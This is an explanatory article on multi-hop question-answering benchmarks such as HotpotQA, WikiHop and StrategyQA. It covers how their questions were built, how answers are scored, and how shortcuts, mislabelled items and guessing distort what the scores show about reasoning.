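# Multi-hop reasoning benchmarks: what HotpotQA, StrategyQA and their successors measure, and where they fall short

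## What a multi-hop question is

To answer a multi-hop question, a reader has to combine more than one fact. An example is "When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" The reader works out that the singer and songwriter is Thom Yorke, then looks up when Yorke was born (7 October 1968). Each step of finding or inferring a fact on the way to the answer is called a hop. Yorke, who is not named in the question, is the bridge entity, which is the person, place or thing found in one hop that the next hop is about.

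This example comes from *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), which introduced about 113,000 questions that crowd workers had written from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. HotpotQA and StrategyQA, a 2021 collection of yes/no questions whose wording leaves the steps unstated, are the best-known tests of whether a language model can reason in steps. Researchers score a model by comparing its answers with stored ones. Whether that score measures reasoning in steps has been disputed almost since the tests appeared.

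A compact notation helps in following the dispute. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (a different Yang), treat a relation as a function that takes one entity and returns another. A two-hop fact is then

r2(r1(e1)) = e3, with e2 = r1(e1) as the bridge entity.

In the Radiohead question, e1 is Radiohead, r1 is "singer and songwriter of", e2 is Thom Yorke, r2 is "date of birth of" and e3 is his date of birth. Their own example is "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'", where e2 is Stevie Wonder and e3 is his mother, Lula. The bridge need not be a person. One bridge in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) is 1984, which the question describes only as the year Scarlett Johansson was born.

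Some multi-hop questions have no bridge entity. "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?", also from the HotpotQA paper, names both players, so the reader can do the two look-ups in either order.

### Counting the hops

Researchers do not agree on what a hop is. Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, note that a hop is a move between documents in one test and between sections of a single long document in another. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) defines the number of hops as the number of different documents the model draws on, however much it takes from each. If one page on Radiohead gave both Yorke's name and his birthday, the question would have one hop under this definition but two under the definition above, because the reader still needs two facts.

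Whether a question is multi-hop depends as much on the text as on the question. The HotpotQA website gives the example "In which city was Facebook launched?" According to Wikipedia's page on Mark Zuckerberg, he and his co-founders launched Facebook from Harvard, and the page on Harvard placed the university in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Facebook's own page did not mention the city at the time, according to the website. If it had, the question would have needed only one hop.

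Mavi and colleagues formally define a question as multi-hop when some set of two or more contexts, such as sentences, documents or images, together entails the answer. They require more than one context in order to exclude questions that a reader can solve in a single hop, but the condition doesn't exclude them. If one paragraph is enough to answer a question, then that paragraph plus any other is also enough. The definition needs the stronger condition that no single context suffices. Their survey does list ensuring this among the difficulties of building a dataset. It is hard to guarantee because it must hold for every passage a model might see, not only the two that the question's writer had in mind.

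### From one paragraph to several

*SQuAD*, the standard reading test of the mid-2010s, was not designed to test multi-hop reasoning. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) collected 107,785 questions by showing crowd workers one Wikipedia paragraph at a time and asking for up to five questions whose answers were stretches of that paragraph. When they labelled 192 of the questions by hand, only 13.6% required combining several sentences, and nothing in the set-up encouraged workers to use a second article.

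Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel (2017), in *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents*, found a cheap way to make questions that span articles. They started from a knowledge base, which is a store of facts in the form (subject, relation, object). Theirs was Wikidata. The procedure goes like this for the triplet (Hanging Gardens of Mumbai, country, India):

1. Blank out the last slot, so that the "question" is (Hanging Gardens of Mumbai, country, ?). Keep it only if the Wikipedia article on the gardens does not state the answer.
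2. From that article, follow hyperlinks through the opening paragraphs of other articles, up to three documents deep, until the trail reaches entities of the right type, in this case countries.
3. Hand the model all the documents on these trails, with the countries reached, right and wrong, as multiple-choice options.

The model has to find that the gardens are in Mumbai and use another article to establish that Mumbai is in India. Pakistan, Iran and Somalia are also answer choices because the chain of articles includes one on the Arabian Sea. The resulting set, WikiHop, has 51,318 questions. It and a smaller set about drug interactions form the QAngaroo collection.

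The method produced a large dataset with a ready-made answer key, plausible wrong options and a known path from question to answer, but human checks found problems with many items. Welbl and colleagues showed crowd workers the documents on the path and asked whether the fact followed from them. Where a majority agreed on a verdict, the fact did not follow in 25.9% of cases. Among the items whose answer did follow, or probably did, the majority judged a single document to be enough in 44.1%. One such item concerned the citizenship of Witold Cichy. The intended path runs from his birthplace to a second article that places the town in Poland, but the first article already calls him a Polish footballer.

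They also found a worse problem. Certain documents tended to appear with certain answers. For example, if the documents included the article on London, the answer was likely to be the United Kingdom. A rule that used only this pattern and ignored the question got 74.6% right. They discarded items containing such pairs, which cut the training set from 527,773 to 43,738, and the rule's score fell to 36.7%. BiDAF, the better of the two neural models they tested, scored 42.9% on the filtered set, only six points more. When they replaced the answer options with random placeholder names, the rule scored 7.4% and BiDAF 54.5%, so BiDAF was getting something from the text, though nobody could have told how much from a score on the original data alone.

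Talmor and Berant (2018), in *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions*, instead built each question before looking for any text. They took simple questions paired with queries to Freebase, another knowledge base, and had a program make the queries more complicated. The program then produced a clumsy English version, such as "What movies have robert pattinson starred in and that was produced by Erwin Stoff?", and a crowd worker rewrote it as "Which Robert Pattinson film was produced by Erwin Stoff?" They got each answer by running the query. The resulting dataset, ComplexWebQuestions, has 34,689 questions, which a model has to answer by searching the web.

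About 45% of these questions are compositions, written r2(r1(e1)), and another 45% are conjunctions, where the answer must meet two conditions. Some are both, such as one asking which Euro 2012 host city was the birthplace of the author of "Without End". Two authors fit, Ken Follett and Adam Zagajewski, so r1 returns a set instead of a single bridge entity. Follett was born in Cardiff and Zagajewski in Lviv, and only Lviv hosted matches. The function notation needs additional set operations to cover such a case.

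Talmor and Berant concede that automatic generation makes the mix of questions artificial. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) checked 300 ComplexWebQuestions items by hand and judged only 49.3% correct. Some of the stored answers are out of date. In the parent dataset, for example, the answer to "Who is the president of Peru now?" is a man who left office in 2016. Other items failed because the question was badly formed, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues were also presenting their own replacement dataset. Still, a model that answered every question truthfully would lose many points on ComplexWebQuestions.

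Yang, Qi and colleagues had other criticisms of both datasets. Questions generated by a program can cover only the relations in its knowledge base, and WikiHop has just 277 kinds of query. The program also doesn't identify which sentences settle the answer. The researchers had people write questions from text instead.

### Scoring an answer

SQuAD's two scoring rules carried over to HotpotQA and most of its successors. Both ignore punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Exact match gives 1 if the model's answer is identical to a stored answer and 0 otherwise. Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit. Precision P is the share of the words in the model's answer that also occur in the stored answer, recall R is the share of the words in the stored answer that also occur in the model's, and

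F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If a question has several stored answers, the model's highest F1 score against any of them is used. The dataset score is the average over all questions.

Rajpurkar and colleagues mention a case in which one person answered "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". If the longer phrase is the stored answer and the shorter one is the model's, exact match is 0. The F1 calculation drops "the", which leaves four words in the stored answer. Both of the model's words are among them, so P = 2/2 = 1 and R = 2/4 = 0.5, and F1 = (2 × 1 × 0.5) / 1.5, or about 0.67. Differences like this are common enough that people scored against one another on SQuAD reached only 77.0% exact match and an F1 of 86.8%.

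F1 measures only shared words. A model that answers the Radiohead question with "7 October 1969" also scores 0.67, despite getting the year wrong, because two of its three words match the stored date. Correct answers can also be marked wrong. Zhang and colleagues cite a question whose stored answer is "AUD", for which the reply "Australian dollar" fails on exact match. It would also score 0 on F1, since the two answers have no word in common.

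### Three ways to put the question

Researchers can put the same question to a model in three ways, and the scores do not mean the same thing.

Benchmark designers can either give the model the paragraphs it needs or make it search for them. In HotpotQA's distractor setting, the model gets ten paragraphs, including the two "gold" paragraphs used to write the question. The answer is certain to be there, so the score reflects how well the model reads, meaning how well it picks out the relevant passages and connects them. In the full-wiki setting, the model must search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, so it can also fail because it never found the evidence. Yang, Qi and colleagues tested one trained model on ten paragraphs in both settings, changing only where the paragraphs came from. It scored 45.5% exact match when the gold paragraphs were guaranteed and 25.2% when the ten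 were the top results of a word-matching search. The model's reading ability was the same in both tests, so a full-wiki score is weak evidence about reasoning unless one also knows how good the search was.

The remaining option is to supply no text, which researchers call closed-book. (The survey by Mavi and colleagues uses "closed-domain" for a different setting, in which the paragraphs come with the question.) The model must already know the facts, so its score reflects both what it learned in training and how it combines those facts. Kim, Park and Han (2026) used this setting in *Hi-Q* to check their search system, which splits a question into sub-questions whenever the passages it has retrieved do not yield an answer. They tested GPT-4o-mini with and without search on 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and two later multi-hop sets.

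| Question set | No text (exact match / F1) | Hi-Q searching the complete corpus (exact match / F1) |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 29.4 / 39.7 | 57.4 / 69.9 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 23.1 / 28.8 | 62.0 / 71.4 |
| MuSiQue | 13.1 / 21.7 | 37.4 / 50.6 |

On HotpotQA, the model scores about half as high from memory alone as it does with search. Stronger models can answer more from memory. GPT-5 with no text scored 25.0% exact match on MuSiQue, slightly above the 24.4% GPT-4o-mini scored when searching the whole corpus with an established step-by-step method. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5 write the search queries, it often included bridge entities that no search had returned. They concluded that answer accuracy becomes a weaker measure of retrieval as models improve, and kept the older model for their main comparisons.

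*Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) seems to point the other way. Every model's score on MuSiQue fell to nearly zero when the experimenters removed all the documents, and most of the models answered "Unanswerable". The experimenters took this as confirmation that the models rely on the documents and not on memory. That seems too quick, because a model that declines to answer without the documents may still remember the answer, and may still use that memory when it has them.

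A correct closed-book answer doesn't show how the model got it. The model may have recalled that Yorke sings for Radiohead and then recalled his birthday, or it may have seen the band and the date together so often in training that it can answer without identifying Yorke. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues point out that if a model stores the combined fact separately, correcting one of the underlying facts will not correct the combination.

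### From a right answer to a chain of steps

People who read these scores as evidence of reasoning assume, usually without saying so, that a model that correctly answers a question with several steps took those steps. Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, describe this as the common interpretation of multi-hop accuracy. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) similarly notes that researchers often credit gains in accuracy to better reasoning when better retrieval, memorization or task-specific tricks could also explain them.

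The inference holds only if there was no other way to get the answer. Tao and colleagues name three other ways. The model may recall the answer outright. It may find evidence that the question's writer did not mark, as with the Polish footballer. Or it may follow a surface cue, as the rule about London did. Each is a shortcut, meaning that it reaches the right answer but skips one or more of the intended hops, and a score alone does not show whether the model took one.

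A higher score shows that one model reasons better overall than another only if shortcuts help both models about equally. We can't safely assume that they do, because GPT-5 scores nearly twice as high as GPT-4o-mini on MuSiQue when neither is given the passages.

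## How HotpotQA was built

The process used to write a question largely determines whether answering it takes all the intended steps. For HotpotQA, Yang and colleagues had crowd workers write questions from sets of Wikipedia paragraphs. In pilot studies, for most arbitrarily chosen sets, workers could not write a sensible question that drew on every paragraph, so the team used Wikipedia's hyperlinks to find related paragraphs.

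### Pairing the paragraphs

HotpotQA uses the hyperlinks in the first paragraph of every article in the English Wikipedia of 1 October 2017. These links form a directed graph, in which an edge (a, b) means that the first paragraph of article a links to article b. First paragraphs tend to hold the facts people would ask about. A link usually reflects a relation between the two subjects, and it also shows which subject a name refers to. For example, a link on "Paris" may lead to the city or to the Trojan prince.

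If a is Radiohead and b is Thom Yorke, b can serve as the bridge entity of a question that starts from a. Some pages make poor choices for b. Many pages link to countries they have little in common with, and few crowd workers can write a good question about something as technical as the IPv4 protocol. Yang and colleagues therefore allowed only pages from hand-picked categories as b. They sampled pairs from each of 591 categories in Wikipedia's lists of popular pages, checked by hand whether someone could ask a multi-hop question about each pair, and kept the categories where this was usually possible.

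For comparison questions, which don't need a link, the team picked 42 lists of similar things, such as the highest mountains on Earth, and paired entries from the same list.

A program then chose what each worker would see:

1. With probability 0.75, it picked a page b at random from the approved set, then picked at random one of the articles a that link to b. The worker wrote a question about the two first paragraphs.
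2. Otherwise, it picked one of the 42 lists, favouring longer ones, and two entities from that list. Half the time it asked the worker for a yes/no question comparing them, and half the time for a comparison whose answer is a stretch of text.
3. In every case, the worker also marked the sentences that settle the answer, which are the supporting facts.

The target was therefore three chain questions for every comparison question. In a chain question, which the HotpotQA paper calls a "bridge question", the reader must answer one sub-question before they can ask a later one. Because the program picked the linked-to page, b, first, a page with thousands of incoming links was no more likely to be chosen than a page with ten.

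HotpotQA includes yes/no questions because some comparison questions can be answered from a single article. For example, the Iron Maiden article alone is enough to answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?", while "Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?" requires both bands' articles.

### Writing the question

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the questions. They had to use complete names so that a question would still make sense to a reader who had all of Wikipedia to search. Some bonuses went to whoever had produced the most examples in each batch of 200, and others depended on examples per hour. Neither scheme paid extra for questions that needed both paragraphs.

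One example in the paper pairs the first paragraphs of *Return to Olympus*, an album, and Mother Love Bone, a Seattle rock band. The worker's question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of "Apple". With the album's sentences numbered 1 to 3 and the band's 4 to 8, the intended solution goes like this:

1. Sentences 4, 6 and 7 establish that Mother Love Bone was a rock band, that Andrew Wood was its frontman, and that Wood died days before its debut album, "Apple", was due out. The member is Andrew Wood.
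2. Sentences 1 and 2 establish that *Return to Olympus* is the only album by Malfunkshun and that Andrew Wood was Malfunkshun's lead singer. The answer is Malfunkshun.

The worker marked those five sentences as supporting facts, which researchers can use to train a model and to score whether it picks out the right sentences. Five is more than usual. Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli (2025), in *Bactrainus*, counted the supporting facts for 7,405 HotpotQA questions and found that 4,990 have two, 1,774 have three and 641 have four or more.

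The bridge entity is Wood, who is the subject of neither article. The Mother Love Bone paragraph never mentions the album, so the link must run from the album to the band, which makes the band b. But the question names the band, and the worker connected the two paragraphs through Wood instead. The procedure doesn't require a question to follow the link or to need both paragraphs. Even in this example, the album's paragraph is almost enough to answer the question, because sentence 2 describes Malfunkshun's late singer as "later of Mother Love Bone".

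### Choosing the test questions

Yang and colleagues collected 112,779 valid questions and sorted them by difficulty.

| Split | Questions | How they were chosen |
|---|---|---|
| train-easy | 18,089 | Written by prolific workers whose questions mostly needed one paragraph |
| train-medium | 56,814 | Answered correctly, with high confidence, by the 2018 baseline |
| train-hard | 15,661 | Random share of the remainder |
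| development | 7,405 | Random share of the remainder |
| test, distractor setting | 7,405 | Random share of the remainder |
| test, full-wiki setting | 7,405 | Random share of the remainder |

To set aside single-hop questions, the researchers read three to ten questions by each of the most productive workers, who together had written more than 70% of the data. If an overwhelming share of a worker's sample needed only one paragraph, they moved all of that worker's questions into train-easy. Because they filtered by worker, a single-hop question by someone who usually wrote multi-hop ones stayed out of train-easy.

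Yang and colleagues then trained a neural question-answering model, their baseline, on the other 94,690 questions by three-fold cross-validation. They split the questions into three parts, trained the model on two and tested it on the third, and rotated the parts so that it answered every question without having trained on it. The 60% that it answered correctly and with high confidence became train-medium. They took the development and test questions from the remaining 37,876 because they wanted the benchmark to consist of questions that the methods of the day could not answer.

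"Hard" therefore means hard for one model from 2018, not that the questions have more hops. In samples the team checked by hand, 93.3% of train-medium questions and 92.0% of development set questions were multi-hop. Finding the paragraphs by search was also about as difficult for train-medium questions as for hard ones.

The filter probably put nearly all the wrongly labelled questions in the pool among the hard ones, because a model is unlikely to give the stored answer when that answer is wrong. Hard questions make up 40% of the pool, so wrong labels could be up to two and a half times as common among them as in the pool as a whole.

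### The two settings

For the distractor setting, Yang and colleagues used each question as a search query and took eight Wikipedia paragraphs with high tf-idf scores, which count shared words and two-word phrases and give more weight to rare ones. They shuffled these distractors with the two gold paragraphs. The distractors share wording with the question, but this procedure does not ensure that any of them offers a plausible wrong answer.

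In the full-wiki setting, the model must search the first paragraphs of more than five million Wikipedia articles. This setting has its own test questions because each distractor question comes with ten paragraphs that include the gold ones, which would reveal what the model is supposed to find. The baseline's search used word overlap to narrow Wikipedia to at most 5,000 candidates, then passed the ten best tf-idf matches to the question-answering model. Gold paragraphs ranked 314th on average.

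### What kinds of question came out

Yang and colleagues sampled 100 questions from the development and test sets and sorted them by the reasoning they require.

| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: find the bridge entity, then a fact about it | 42% | Which team does the most valuable player of the 2015 Diamond Head Classic play for? |
| Comparison of two entities | 27% | "Did LostAlone and Guster have the same number of members?" |
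| Intersection: find the entity that has several properties | 15% | "Which former member of the Pittsburgh Pirates was nicknamed 'The Cobra'?" |
| Property inferred through a bridge | 6% | Which city is a Marine Corps unit in, given the air station where it is based? |
| Other, with more than two supporting facts | 2% | Which other towns merged into the ward that gave Yodobashi Camera its name? |
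| Single-hop | 6% | |
| Unanswerable | 2% | |

The program was meant to produce 75% chain questions, but only 42% of the sample clearly are. Workers who saw a linked pair often wrote a question that combines two descriptions of one thing. If a question asks about a Pirates player known as "The Cobra", for example, a reader can check the team and the nickname in either order. Comparison and intersection questions together also make up 42%, so a HotpotQA score averages over questions whose hops must be done in order and about as many whose hops can be done in any order.

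The filter changed this mix. Intersection questions made up 32% of a train-medium sample but 15% of the development sample, because the baseline had learned to answer many of them. In a sample of 100 questions, the larger shares could be off by nearly ten percentage points either way. The 6% figure for single-hop questions is the dataset makers' judgement, and later researchers have disputed how many of the questions need two hops.

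### Scores in 2018 and now

The baseline, adapted from a reader that did well on SQuAD, scored an answer F1 of 58.99 in the distractor setting and 34.40 in the full-wiki setting. Even when Yang and colleagues gave it just the supporting sentences, it reached only 66.98 on the development set.

The HotpotQA paper estimated human performance at 91.40 F1. At least three additional workers answered each of 1,000 questions from the development and test sets. The paper then treated the question writer's original answer as the prediction and scored it against whichever new answer matched it best. The score therefore measures how closely the writer's wording matched the most similar of several other people's answers. Exact match was 83.60%, so for about one question in six, nobody else gave quite the same answer as the writer.

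On those same 1,000 questions, the baseline scored 68.99 F1 with distractors, 22 points below the human score. The headline figures show a 32-point gap because they use the baseline's score on the full test set, which was ten points lower. That difference is larger than chance would produce in a random sample of 1,000 questions, and the paper does not explain it.

Specialised systems have since closed most of the gap to human performance. As of June 2025, the best entry on the HotpotQA leaderboard for the distractor setting was Beam Retrieval, a 2023 system that tracks several candidate chains of passages as it searches. It scored 85.04 F1. The best full-wiki entry, AISO from 2021, scored 80.52. Barati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open-weight language model, to select paragraphs, then sentences, and then answer. Their best system reached 89.01 on the development set, about two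 points short of the human estimate.

Fine-tuning was important there. When Barati and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 models all the paragraphs instead of only the supporting facts, F1 fell by 17 to 21 points, a large loss for both the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models. Training on some 90,000 HotpotQA questions presumably also teaches a model how crowd workers phrase their answers, which raises its F1.

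General-purpose models are now mostly tested without such training, and another language model often grades the answers. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reasoning Diverges*, tested ten open-weight models in the distractor setting. With chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, accuracy ranged from 59.2% for Qwen2.5-7B to 82.8% for Qwen3-14B. The larger Qwen3-32B scored 80.8%. Having several copies of a model debate the earliest step on which they disagreed raised the best result only to 84.6%.

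Tao and colleagues tested three newer models on 300 HotpotQA questions in 2026. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash both scored 80.7%, and Qwen 3.7 Max scored 82.3%. These accuracies can't be compared directly with the F1 scores, so they don't show that the newer models are worse than Beam Retrieval. Oddly, though, models of such different sizes and ages all scored near 80%.

### Wrong labels and right answers marked wrong

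Flawed questions explain much of the error that leading models show on HotpotQA. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues gave 250 HotpotQA questions to a range of leading models and reread every question that at least one model got wrong. They discarded 66 questions as ambiguous or badly written and corrected the listed answers to 6 more. On the remaining 184 questions, the 24 models tested made an average of 2.3 errors each. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet made none, and the weakest model, Mistral Small, made ten.

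Vendrow and colleagues attribute 91% of the models' errors on the original questions to the benchmark. That percentage implies that the models averaged about 26 errors on 250 questions, or roughly 90% accuracy, well above the 81% or so that Tao and colleagues report for newer models. The two groups used different samples and probably different standards for accepting an answer, and these differences seem to affect measured accuracy more than a year and a half of progress in the models.

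The exact figures are open to doubt. The auditors could only discard questions that some model had failed, so they may have removed some difficult questions along with the flawed ones, and deciding when a question is too open-ended to keep takes judgement. But they would have missed any flawed question on which every model agreed with the stored answer, so Vendrow and colleagues regard their error count as a lower bound. Their sample also came from the public development set, where the 2018 filter probably concentrated the flawed questions.

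Many of the answers marked wrong are other names for the right one. One question asks for the Mexican and American film actress whose French voice is Ethel Houbiers. The stored answer is "Salma Hayek Pinault". A model that replies "Salma Hayek" scores 0 on exact match and 0.8 on F1, although the article on Houbiers calls the actress Salma Hayek. Vendrow and colleagues did not count cases like this as mislabelled, and they had GPT-4o accept equivalent answers when they scored the original questions. String matching would therefore have lowered the models' scores further.

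Two teams had found the same problems in 2023 while working out why their own systems failed. *CRITIC* has a model check its draft answer with outside tools and revise it. The team counted an answer as correct if its F1 was above 0.6, which is loose enough to accept the wrong birth date for Thom Yorke in the earlier example. They then examined 100 HotpotQA cases by hand. In 29% of the failures from plain chain-of-thought prompting, the model's answer was right, and the stored answer was either wrong or worded differently. Flaws in the test account for more of a system's remaining errors as the system improves, and the share was 49% after the model had checked its work with tools. That figure includes a few stored answers that had gone out of date.

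*Probabilistic Tree-of-thought Reasoning for Answering Knowledge-intensive Complex Questions* (2023) classifies 150 of its system's errors, 50 of them from HotpotQA. Some of these answers were aliases of the stored answer, and others were for questions with several correct answers, of which the dataset stores only some. Genuine failures of search, reasoning or splitting up the question still made up more than 30% of the errors on each dataset.

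The wording of HotpotQA questions is also a problem. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024) found their grammar so often unnatural that it had GPT-4 rewrite them before using them as source material.

The usual remedy for the flaws of string matching is to have a language model judge whether a reply is correct, given the question and the stored answer. *Long-Context Reasoning Through Proxy-Based Chain-of-Thought Tuning* (2026) uses GPT-5-mini as the judge for HotpotQA. Its prompt includes an example where the stored answers are "William Shakespeare" and "Roma Gill", so "W Shakespeare" counts as correct and "Roma Shakespeare" does not. The prompt comes from a 2024 study by Sun and colleagues, who found that the judge's verdicts matched people's 98% of the time. They must have used an older model, since GPT-5-mini did not yet exist. Because the judge relies on the stored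 answer, it will mark a correct reply as wrong if the stored answer is wrong or out of date.

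## How StrategyQA was built, and what yes/no answers can show

Every answer in StrategyQA is yes or no, which avoids disputes over wording but lets a model get half the questions right by guessing. Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) accepted this limit in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* so they could concentrate on making the task harder, with questions that don't state the steps needed to answer them.

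### Questions that leave out the steps

To answer "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", a reader has to think of comparing when Aristotle lived with when the laptop was invented. Geva and colleagues call the plan for answering such a question a strategy, and they call the question implicit because its wording doesn't state the plan. "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?" takes the same steps, but it is explicit because its wording makes the comparison clear.

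The difference between explicit and implicit questions is hard to define exactly, so the StrategyQA paper offers a rule of thumb. A question is explicit if its decomposition, a list of single-step sub-questions, needs only words from the question, their inflections, and function words such as "the" and "when". It is implicit if the decomposition needs new content words. "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" is implicit because breaking it down requires words like "live" and "invented". "Are sharks faster than crabs?" also takes several steps, but it is explicit because its sub-questions, "How fast are sharks?" and "How fast are crabs?", add no new content words.

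The rule has a gap. Geva and colleagues class "Are more watermelons grown in Texas than in Antarctica?" as implicit because a reader can answer it by thinking about the climate. But a reader could also ask how many watermelons each place grows and compare the numbers, using only words from the question. Likewise, one could break down the laptop question into "What items did Aristotle use?" and "Is a laptop among them?" Geva and colleagues reject that version because no text lists everything Aristotle used. Whether a question is implicit therefore depends partly on which sub-questions the available text can answer, which is Wikipedia in this case. (Questions that name their own steps also cause trouble for tests of search, for which *Demystifying deep search* (2025) presents a set without such hints.)

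In StrategyQA, a step is either a look-up or a logical operation on earlier answers. The laptop question needs only two facts from the text but has three steps, because comparing the dates also counts as a step. Step counts in StrategyQA are therefore higher than hop counts in datasets that count documents.

### Writing the questions

Geva and colleagues thought that showing workers whole paragraphs, as HotpotQA did, limits creativity and leads them to reuse the paragraphs' wording, which gives models a shortcut. They showed their own workers almost nothing:

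1. **Question.** A program gave the worker the title of a popular Wikipedia page, such as "silk", with a short description and a required answer, yes or no. It favoured whichever answer was rarer so far. The worker wrote a question with that answer and listed the facts needed to reach it.
2. **Filter.** Several models tried to answer the question, and the system rejected it if too many succeeded.
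3. **Decomposition.** Another worker saw the question, the answer and the facts, and wrote out the steps. For each step, this worker also named a Wikipedia page likely to hold the answer, which discouraged steps like "What items did Aristotle use?"
4. **Evidence.** Three workers separately searched Wikipedia for paragraphs that answer each look-up step, and marked the remaining steps as operations.

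People who write many questions tend to repeat themselves, so Geva and colleagues limited how many each worker could write and kept recruiting new workers. They also allowed at most five questions per Wikipedia title. Still, only 29 people wrote the questions, nearly 100 each on average. No one wrote for both the training set and the test set, so a model cannot raise its test score by learning the training writers' habits.

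The filter used versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, that the team had trained on other datasets. Five of these models stayed fixed, and the filter rejected a question if at least four of them answered it correctly. The team retrained three others after every 1,000 new questions so that they would learn patterns in the workers' writing. The filter also rejected a question if all three of these answered it correctly. In total, it rejected 3,305 questions, more than it kept.

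Because the answers are yes or no, many of those rejections may have been luck. If the models guessed randomly and independently, at least four in a group of five would be right on 19% of questions, and all three in a group of three would be right on 12.5%. Together, these chance results would make the filter reject 29% of questions. It would reject more if the models tended to guess alike, which is likely, since they were variants of one another. Some easy questions will also have survived because the models happened to guess wrong.

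### What a decomposition looks like

The Allen Institute for AI, which hosts the dataset, shows a complete entry for the question "Can sunlight travel to the deepest part of the Black Sea?" The stored answer is no, and the decomposition is:

1. What is the maximum depth of the Black Sea?
2. How deep can sunlight penetrate a sea?
3. Is #1 less than #2?

"#1" and "#2" stand for the answers to steps 1 and 2. According to the question writer's facts, the sea is at most 2,212 metres deep and sunlight doesn't reach below 1,000 metres. Step 3 therefore becomes "Is 2,212 less than 1,000?", and the answer is "no". The entry lists evidence paragraphs for the first two steps but not their answers.

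A reader can do these two look-ups in either order, but in other questions each step needs the answer to the one before. For "Can a microwave melt a Toyota Prius battery?", the steps are to find what kind of battery the car uses, what that battery is made of, the melting point of that material, and whether a microwave can reach that temperature. A program checked that a later step uses the answer to every step except the last, and that no steps depend on each other in a loop.

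### The finished dataset

Workers finished 2,835 questions. Geva and colleagues dropped 55 whose answers the decomposition writers had marked as wrong, leaving 2,290 for training and 490 for testing. The questions average under ten words, compared with 13.7 in HotpotQA, and take about three steps to answer on average, of which about two are look-ups. They require varied strategies. In a sample of 100, the most common, reasoning about physical properties, accounted for only 13%, and comparing dates, as in the Aristotle question, accounted for 10%.

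Two of the dataset's creators also checked 100 training questions against their own definitions. They judged 95.5% to be multi-step, but only 81% to be both multi-step and implicit, the kind of question the dataset is meant to test.

### Scores in 2021 and now

Geva and colleagues measured human accuracy at 87% by answering 100 of the questions themselves, with access to Wikipedia. They could reveal a question's decomposition, and did so for 14% of the questions. They attributed ten of their 13 errors to difficulty finding evidence and the other three to ambiguous questions. Readers who hadn't built the dataset might do worse.

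The StrategyQA paper's abstract reports about 66% accuracy for the best model of the time, while its detailed results give 63.6% for the best system that had no help from human annotations. Always answering "no" would score 53.9%. The 63.6% model was given no supporting text, and adding the top search results did not raise its score. With the paragraphs that the workers had chosen as evidence, it reached 70.7%.

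Newer StrategyQA tests differ in what they give the model. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, tested two small open-weight models, apparently on the questions alone, asking for an immediate answer in one run and step-by-step reasoning in the other. Gao and colleagues put the facts listed for each question in the prompt, and their ten models scored between 86.7% and 95.8% with chain-of-thought reasoning.

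| Model | Facts supplied? | Immediate answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 64% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 69% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | | 89.6% |
| Qwen3-32B (2025) | Yes | | 94.2% |
| Gemma3-12B (2025) | Yes | | 95.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (2026) | Yes | | 90.7% |

The same Qwen2.5-7B model scores about 16 points higher when it has the facts. The two teams may have used different questions and they graded answers differently, so the exact gap is uncertain, but a gain is to be expected because the facts both supply missing knowledge and reveal the strategy. Someone who reads that the Black Sea is 2,212 metres deep and that sunlight stops at 1,000 metres no longer has to work out what to compare, and only has to make the comparison. Scores above 90% with the facts supplied are therefore weak evidence of whether a model can find a strategy, which is what StrategyQA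 was meant to test.

The scores without facts have a different weakness, because some newer models may have seen the answers in training. The public test file contains no answers, so researchers often test on questions from the training file, whose answers have been public since 2021.

### Correcting for guesses

A simple correction estimates how many questions a model actually knew. Suppose it knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest. It gets all of the first group right and half of the second, so its accuracy is

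a = k + (1 − k)/2 = (1 + k)/2, which gives k = 2a − 1.

An accuracy of 66% then means the model knew 32% of the answers, and 87% means the human testers knew 74%. The 21-point gap in accuracy is therefore a 42-point gap in answers known. The share of answers Llama 3.1 8B knows rises from 28% when it answers immediately to 50% with chain of thought.

The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly. Models also hold false beliefs, and on a question where its belief is false a model does worse than a coin. If w is the share of questions that it gets wrong for this reason, then

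a = k + (1 − k − w)/2, so 2a − 1 = k − w.

The simple correction therefore gives the lowest value of k that fits the score. An accuracy of 66% fits a model that answers 32% of the questions correctly without guessing and guesses on the rest. It also fits one that answers 52% correctly without guessing, is misled on 20% and guesses on 28%. StrategyQA's filter raises w for models like the 2021 baselines, because it kept questions that similar models had got wrong.

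The correction also assumes that guesses are right half the time. The test set has slightly more "no" answers than "yes" answers, so a model that always guesses "no" will be right on about 53.9% of its guesses. If a model guesses this way, a score of 66% means that it answered about 26% of the questions without guessing.

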